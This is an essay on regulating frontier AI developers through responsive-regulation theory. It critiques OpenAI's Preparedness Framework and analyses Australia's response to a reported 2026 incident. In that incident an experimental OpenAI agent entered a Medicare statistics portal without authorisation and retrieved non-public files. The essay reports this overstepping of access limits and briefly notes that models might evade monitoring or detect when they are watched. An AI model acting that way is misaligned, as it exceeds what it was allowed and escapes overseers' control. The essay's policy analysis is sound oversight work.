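Researchers at ANU and elsewhere examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework line by line in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). Henne became a co-author for the paper's FAccT 2026 version, according to *Dr Lorenn Ruster*, the University of Notre Dame Australia's profile of another co-author. FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

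Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory, which asks what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for a particular person. They sorted the provisions of OpenAI's framework with six verbs: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate refuses entry. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe something that a person can't get around. They applied the verbs to OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. To see which dangers the framework covered, they compared it with a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories.

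The framework calls for systematic testing in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues matched these to parts of three of the catalogue's categories. Three more categories get some research, and OpenAI may examine the other 18 but doesn't have to. The low count is less damning than it looks because OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and many of the 18 categories, such as unequal performance across groups, seldom involve such harm. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that the company tests for several of them elsewhere.

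The study also finds that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. Its evidence is that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions, and that it had earlier released its o1 model with a "medium" rating for biological and chemical risks. But in that case "medium" meant that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. By the study's own definitions, "allows" would be more accurate than "encourages".

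The most important finding is how much power the chief executive has. He, or someone he chooses, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, can reject its advice, and can act without it. The board's committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Coggins and colleagues class these provisions as a request for oversight rather than a demand, partly because the framework is only a PDF. They also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the committee, but he had already left it in September 2024.

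By that reasoning, no company could make a demand of itself in writing, so the study's main conclusion follows partly from its method. Demands have to come from outside the document, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to agree to some when it restructured in 2025, including a committee under the nonprofit parent that can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing the company as closely as was intended under the agreements. It adds that much of the relevant information isn't public.

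The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival. When OpenAI introduced this version of the framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. OpenAI could revise the framework without outside approval, whereas under Braithwaite's scheme an agency would have had to approve the revision and could have asked who would check OpenAI's assessment of its rival.

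The April 2025 version still seems to apply, but OpenAI may soon replace it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. This shows that the company will sometimes apply its highest label to its own product, but it also decided for itself which safeguards would be enough.

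### Ritualism and ethics-washing

The idea of ritualism Henne warned about comes from the nursing home research, which John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite brought together in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007). Suppose an inspector finds that a resident has bedsores because staff leave her lying in one position. The home writes a new care plan and trains staff to fill in a chart each time they turn her. At the next inspection the chart is complete, whether or not anyone has turned her.

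This research also complicates Braithwaite's earlier case for precise rules. Australian nursing home inspectors, who applied 31 broad standards, such as whether a home felt like a home, agreed with each other more than American inspectors, who applied hundreds of specific rules. The American inspectors couldn't check every rule at every visit, so different inspectors checked different ones. A safety framework that consists of exact test scores would be easier to enforce than one that relies on judgement, but developers could also satisfy it more easily without making a model safer.

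Critics of AI companies more often complain of "ethics-washing", meaning a show of ethical concern intended to improve a company's image or keep regulators away. Unlike an ethics-washer, who knows the procedure is for show, a ritualist may believe in it.

The best available evidence does not fully support either charge. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Staff had become more aware of ethical problems, and companies had made responsible AI work more routine and used more toolkits and guidelines. But many staff still lacked training and support from their employers, and the tools often did not suit their products. Companies had begun to consult users and outside experts, though often awkwardly. Many of these staff seem to care about the goals but lack the means to pursue them,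 which makes it hard to believe that the whole effort is a pretence.

The review can't show how common ritualism is. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Someone who completes a pointless checklist in good faith will describe it to an interviewer as safety work. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research. The review also covers responsible AI across the industry, including fairness and privacy, so it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk at the leading developers.

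More regulation could make ritualism worse. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that companies respond to new AI rules by adding committees and policies, some without the power to stop a product, while their real control over the technology declines. He offers no data, and part of his argument concerns banks and hospitals that buy AI from others, whereas a frontier developer controls its own models. But his example of an advisory committee with no veto fairly describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

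### Making companies answer for their decisions

In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker proposed meta-regulation as an answer to empty compliance. The state would make companies show that their self-regulation works, rather than approve each rule. Parker wanted senior managers to commit to self-regulation, compliance staff to have real influence, and employees, customers and neighbours to have a way to challenge decisions. Companies would measure and publish their results, and regulators would use what they learned to improve the law. Such a regulator might ask an AI developer how often its leaders had rejected safety advice in the past year, and what happened next. The regulator would learn more from the answers than from another description of the committee that gave the advice. Meta-regulation costs less than approving rules, but a regulator that inspects only management systems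 can easily become a ritualist too.

In *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite addressed the ability of large companies to hide who made a decision. If the state fines the company, shareholders pay and the people responsible may keep their jobs, but prosecuting individuals may catch only a scapegoat. Braithwaite had come across drug companies with an executive whom colleagues called the "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Laufer (2019) describes the book as an early and prescient call for individual liability.

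Their scheme makes the company investigate itself. Suppose a developer breaks a legal duty by letting a model reach the internet during a test. A court would order the company to find out who approved the network access, who ignored any warnings, and which procedures failed. The company would report their names, how it had disciplined them and what it had fixed. If the court found the report honest and the response adequate, the company could escape heavier punishment. If the company blamed a junior engineer for a decision made by executives, it would face severe penalties. Like Braithwaite's internal inspectors, the scheme uses knowledge that only insiders have. Its weakness is that the court must be able to recognise a false account, even when the developer makes it highly technical. The scheme also begins only after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace checks before a dangerous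 release.

### Regulators for hire

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets", in which developers don't write their own rules. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy regulation from one of these firms, which writes detailed rules and checks that the developer follows them. The government audits the regulators and can withdraw a licence from one that fails.

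Private regulators could pay AI experts' salaries, which governments struggle to match, and they could compete to invent better and cheaper tests. Unlike developers, they would have no product of their own to release. But their customers would be the companies they regulate. If five frontier developers shared three private regulators, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income or more. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

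Hadfield and Clark expect government oversight to keep lax regulators in check. This could work for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes and see which regulator's clients have too many. The same method wouldn't work for catastrophes, because a careless regulator might have a perfect record until the first one. The government would have to judge the quality of the rules directly, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped the regulators would provide.

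Enforced self-regulation makes better use of what developers know and leaves a public agency responsible for the result. Its danger is that developers understand the rules much better than the officials who approve them. A regulatory market might narrow that gap, but its private regulators would depend on their clients for money. Either arrangement would need Braithwaite's reporting duty, because neither officials nor private regulators are likely to hear about an overruled warning unless someone inside the company has to report it.

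## Could a regulator escalate against a frontier AI developer?

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government for almost 12 weeks. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a plan for mandatory reporting of such incidents and a national AI safety regulator. The plan shows no sign of RegNet's influence, but it includes enough powers to compare with an enforcement pyramid.

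### The Medicare incident

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

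Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese made it public in New York later that month. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* calls it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction.

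OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the breach any sooner.

### What Australia plans to do

In September the government commissioned a "rapid review" from its own agencies, including Services Australia, whose website the agent had entered. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them.

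The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this commits it to less than it seems to, because the reviewers asked it only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of incidents and of misaligned behaviour by AI systems. They also asked agencies to examine criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a possible offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Other recommendations concern the government's own defences, such as training staff and connecting fewer systems to the internet.

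Albanese's plan goes further. It would put six duties on developers of the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that these include letting independent experts evaluate models, maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notifying the government of incidents. The new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't comply.

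None of this is law yet. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reported that officials were still writing the bills when Albanese spoke, and Information Age expects legislation in 2027. A parliamentary committee on AI has since made more than 40 recommendations, which the government has yet to consider, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

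The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's page *Office of AI* dates the office that will draft the new AI standard to 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email, so the breach did not start this process. The page mentions energy, water and copyright as matters for the standard, along with attracting AI training to Australia.

### The plan as an enforcement pyramid

| Step, from the base up | What the Australian plan contains |
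|---|---|
| Advice and persuasion | Talks with the new regulator and the AI Safety Institute |
| Warning, compliance notice or written undertaking | None reported |
| Civil penalty | "Significant penalties", with no amounts yet |
| Criminal prosecution | Options that agencies will examine |
| Order to pause training or withdraw a model | None reported |
| Loss of permission to operate | Perhaps implied, but no licence reported |

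The duties to report incidents and allow evaluations give the regulator the information it needs to decide when to move up the pyramid, but they are not themselves steps on it.

Parliament could easily fill the gap between a conversation and a fine by copying the notices and undertakings in Irish consumer law. The lack of a power to stop a dangerous activity is more serious, because a fine lets the activity continue. Britain has the same problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any power to halt deployment or insist on access to a model.

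The fines may also be too small. In The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, suggested that the government might use its planned penalties for social media companies, which go up to A$109.2 million, as a benchmark. She said a lower figure would look like a slap on the wrist but a much higher one might discourage investment. For a developer with annual revenue of A$30 billion, A$109.2 million is less than 0.4% of revenue, whereas the European Union's maximum of 3% would be A$900 million.

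The government badly wants that investment, and the rapid review urged it to encourage frontier developers to do research and training in Australia. The Hayne commission found that a financial regulator preferred settlements to litigation, even though that regulator was not trying to attract investment. The AI regulator will therefore need some independence from the officials who are seeking it.

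Other writers have used pyramids for AI differently. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), Roger Clarke, a Canberra technology policy consultant, used one to describe layers of regulation. Natural constraints, such as a product's cost, are at the bottom, followed by technical safeguards, self-regulation and forms of shared regulation, with formal law at the top. He recommended co-regulation, in which parliament sets the requirements and penalties and an independent body writes the detailed rules. The body would include representatives of the people AI affects. Australia's plan has no reported equivalent of this body.

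The American legal scholar Orly Lobel's *The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (2025) is a taxonomy of the tools that governments are using or considering, from supportive measures up to bans. Both pyramids help a legislature choose a kind of regulation, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid does for whole industries, but neither covers what a regulator should do when a particular developer ignores its letter.

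### Harm that nobody can undo

If persuasion fails with a nursing home, an inspector can return in a month, but a regulator may not get a second attempt with an AI model that helps someone start a pandemic or that escapes its developer's control. Critics can therefore call it reckless to begin with persuasion. Gunningham and Grabosky made much the same point about environmental law in *Smart Regulation* (1998), arguing that gradual escalation is unsuitable where a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible, because a nuclear plant might explode while the regulator was still escalating.

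Ayres and Braithwaite can reply that their preference for the base is a presumption, which a regulator may override for a good reason. Regulators routinely override it when they require licences. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, yet inspectors still settle many later faults by talking to the airline. An AI regulator could likewise require approval before a developer trains a model likely to have dangerous capabilities, and use persuasion when a report is late or badly written.

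This is a good reply, but it depends on when approval is required. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal model, so a licence to sell models in Australia would not have covered it. OpenAI would have needed approval before training the model or letting it use the internet. Australia could impose such a condition on training within its borders, and Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary committee has recommended conditions of some kind. Australia has much less control over training elsewhere.

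### What the regulator can see

Tit-for-tat depends on noticing when the other side cheats, and AI makes this harder. OpenAI itself may have taken almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done in June. Future models could be even harder to monitor if they solved problems without writing out their reasoning, or could tell when someone was monitoring them. Regulators also depend on what developers choose to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents.

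Developers cannot always see what their models are doing, and regulators have the further problem of not knowing what developers know. Responsive regulation has always addressed this second problem. In October the parliamentary committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If those experts could report without the company's permission, they would resemble Braithwaite's internal inspectors more closely than the outside assessors OpenAI has invited.

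A regulator can't learn from a developer what the developer hasn't noticed, but it can respond to how hard the developer looked. It can ask whether OpenAI kept complete logs, how soon anyone reviewed them, and who could stop a run. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model reaches the internet when it shouldn't. A regulator could test that claim by staging a breach and timing the response. But if models learn to evade the monitoring, a diligent company and a careless one may have equally clean records, leaving the regulator no reliable basis for escalating. It would then have to restrict what models can access, whatever the developer's attitude.

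### Developers in a race

A company cooperates with a regulator partly because it expects to deal with it again. In the earlier illustrative game, complying was the better choice only if the company valued the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. A developer that believes a rival could win the whole market within a year may value next year only half as much as this one, so it would do better to cheat.

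The regulator can partly correct for this by reacting faster. If it reviews the developer every quarter instead of every year, the weight on the next round rises to the fourth root of one half, or about 0.84, and complying is again the developer's better choice. But this assumes the benefits of cheating arrive gradually. A developer that skips a safety test to launch before its rival may collect most of the benefit in the first week. To deter that, the regulator needs either the power to block the launch or a penalty that takes away the gain.

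Racing also gives developers a reason to want regulation. A company that would test for longer if its rivals did too should welcome a rule that binds them all. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia. That is mild evidence at best, since reporting is a much smaller burden on a developer than a delay, and a rule in one country does not bind every rival.

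### Foreign companies and distant regulators

The companies that Australia most wants to regulate are foreign, and Shen pointed out that they could abandon a small market more easily than a large one. Carrying out a threat to close that market would immediately hurt Australian users and might cost the developer little. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar point about Britain, where most leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside its jurisdiction.

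Australia still has some leverage, however. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. Like the pulp mills that Gunningham and his colleagues studied, a data centre cannot move when its neighbours or the government become angry. But in November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. If American companies stopped building in Australia in response, the government would have fewer permits to withhold.

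In their work on smart regulation, RegNet scholars Gunningham and Grabosky give the pyramid three sides, one each for the state, the industry and third parties. A regulator that runs out of steps on its own side can continue on another. For instance, it might warn a factory and then leave an insurer to raise the premium. Gunningham and Grabosky cautioned that some instruments interfere with each other, so adding more doesn't always help.

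A regulator could use the theory of nodal governance to find these allies. In a 2005 article, Burris, Drahos and Shearing asked what each node can do, how its members think, what resources it has, and what institution lets it act. They were especially interested in nodes that bring other nodes together to pool their power. Drahos turned this into networked escalation, in which a weak regulator adds a more powerful ally each time the company refuses. Braithwaite later recommended it for developing countries, whose regulators often cannot afford a long court case against a multinational.

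Suppose an American developer's agent enters an Australian hospital's computers, and the developer refuses to hand over the logs. The regulator might proceed as follows:

1. It asks the AI Safety Institute to examine the hospital's own records and sends the developer specific questions that are harder to brush off.
2. It tells government departments, banks and hospitals that the developer has not answered. Some suspend their contracts, and insurers ask those that don't what they would do after a similar breach.
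3. It sends its evidence to the European Commission, which can demand information from the developer and fine it, and to California, where a serious incident may have triggered a duty to report.
4. It persuades several countries to make market access depend on the same disclosure.

Each step adds someone with a separate reason to act, and the developer can end the process at any point by producing the logs. The Lowy Institute makes the same case for collective action without using the theory, arguing that a company can ignore one country more easily than a bloc.

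The plan could fail if confidentiality law prevents the regulator from sharing its evidence, if the Commission has more urgent cases, or if customers who depend on the model keep using it. Nielsen and Parker found that third parties worry companies without much changing their behaviour, which suggests that step 2 would achieve little by itself. The network needs at least one member with formal power over the developer, which probably means Europe or the United States. Networked escalation also takes weeks or months, so it suits a dispute over logs much better than a model that is already out of control.

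### How rules spread, and who writes them

For *Global Business Regulation* (2000), John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos interviewed about 500 people in business and government to study how countries come to share rules. They found that powerful states sometimes coerced others with trade sanctions, but that rules also spread by modelling, in which one country copies another's solution. This is encouraging for Australia, because a country doesn't need to be powerful to produce a law that others want to copy. Its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, in force since December 2025, helped give it a reputation as a leader in regulating technology companies. A workable Australian law on AI incidents could also spread by modelling.

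The book also describes forum-shifting, in which powerful actors escape rules they dislike by moving a negotiation to a body where they have more influence, or by leaving a body altogether. During the 1980s the United States wanted stronger patents and copyright worldwide, but developing countries could block it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, so it moved the issue into trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market in return. The resulting 1994 TRIPS agreement bound countries that had resisted the same rules elsewhere. An AI developer that disliked its legal duties in Australia could similarly ask the US government to bring them up in trade talks, or press for a technical standard that requires less.

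Technical bodies deserve particular suspicion because few outsiders can follow their work, so a company can capture them without bribing or threatening anyone. Braithwaite and Drahos observed that Boeing had for years written some of the air safety standards that most countries used. AI evaluation has the same weakness, since evaluators depend on developers for access and often for expertise.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX later showed how foreign regulators can provide a check. The US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After a second crash in March 2019 brought the number of deaths to 346, China grounded the aircraft within a day or so, and Australia, Britain and the European Union followed before the United States did. The American agency said it had changed its position because of new evidence, but by then few other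 regulators still allowed the aircraft to fly. Those regulators could stop the aircraft at their own airports, but Australia cannot shut down an AI model running on a server in Texas.

### Rules made after an incident

Governments often make rules after a disaster, when the public is frightened and wants action. In *The Paradox of Regulation* (2011), the Melbourne criminologist Fiona Haines examined Australian reforms after a fatal gas plant explosion, the collapse of a large insurer and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She distinguished three kinds of risk these reforms address. Actuarial risk is the chance of the harm itself, sociocultural risk is the threat to people's sense of security, and political risk is the threat to a government's legitimacy. A reform can reduce political risk while leaving actuarial risk almost unchanged.

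Australia's response includes both kinds of measure. Connecting fewer government systems to the internet would directly reduce the chance of another such breach, though it has attracted much less attention than the proposed criminal offence. EconoTimes reports that the government presents its six duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, and Albanese called "social licence" critical. Restoring confidence is a reasonable aim if it is deserved. But the government has withheld the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether its remedies match what went wrong.

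New rules can also make a hazard worse. Grabosky's *Counterproductive Regulation* (1995) catalogued ways this happens, including rules that move a harmful activity elsewhere and rules that reward the wrong behaviour. Heavy penalties for AI incidents could do both. A developer might move its riskiest experiments to a country where regulators don't ask about them. It might also stop looking for old incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through its records, and if each discovery leads to a prosecution, the next company may decide against such a review. The law could counter this by requiring developers to keep and search their logs, and by punishing a breach much less when the company reports it promptly than when somebody else uncovers it.
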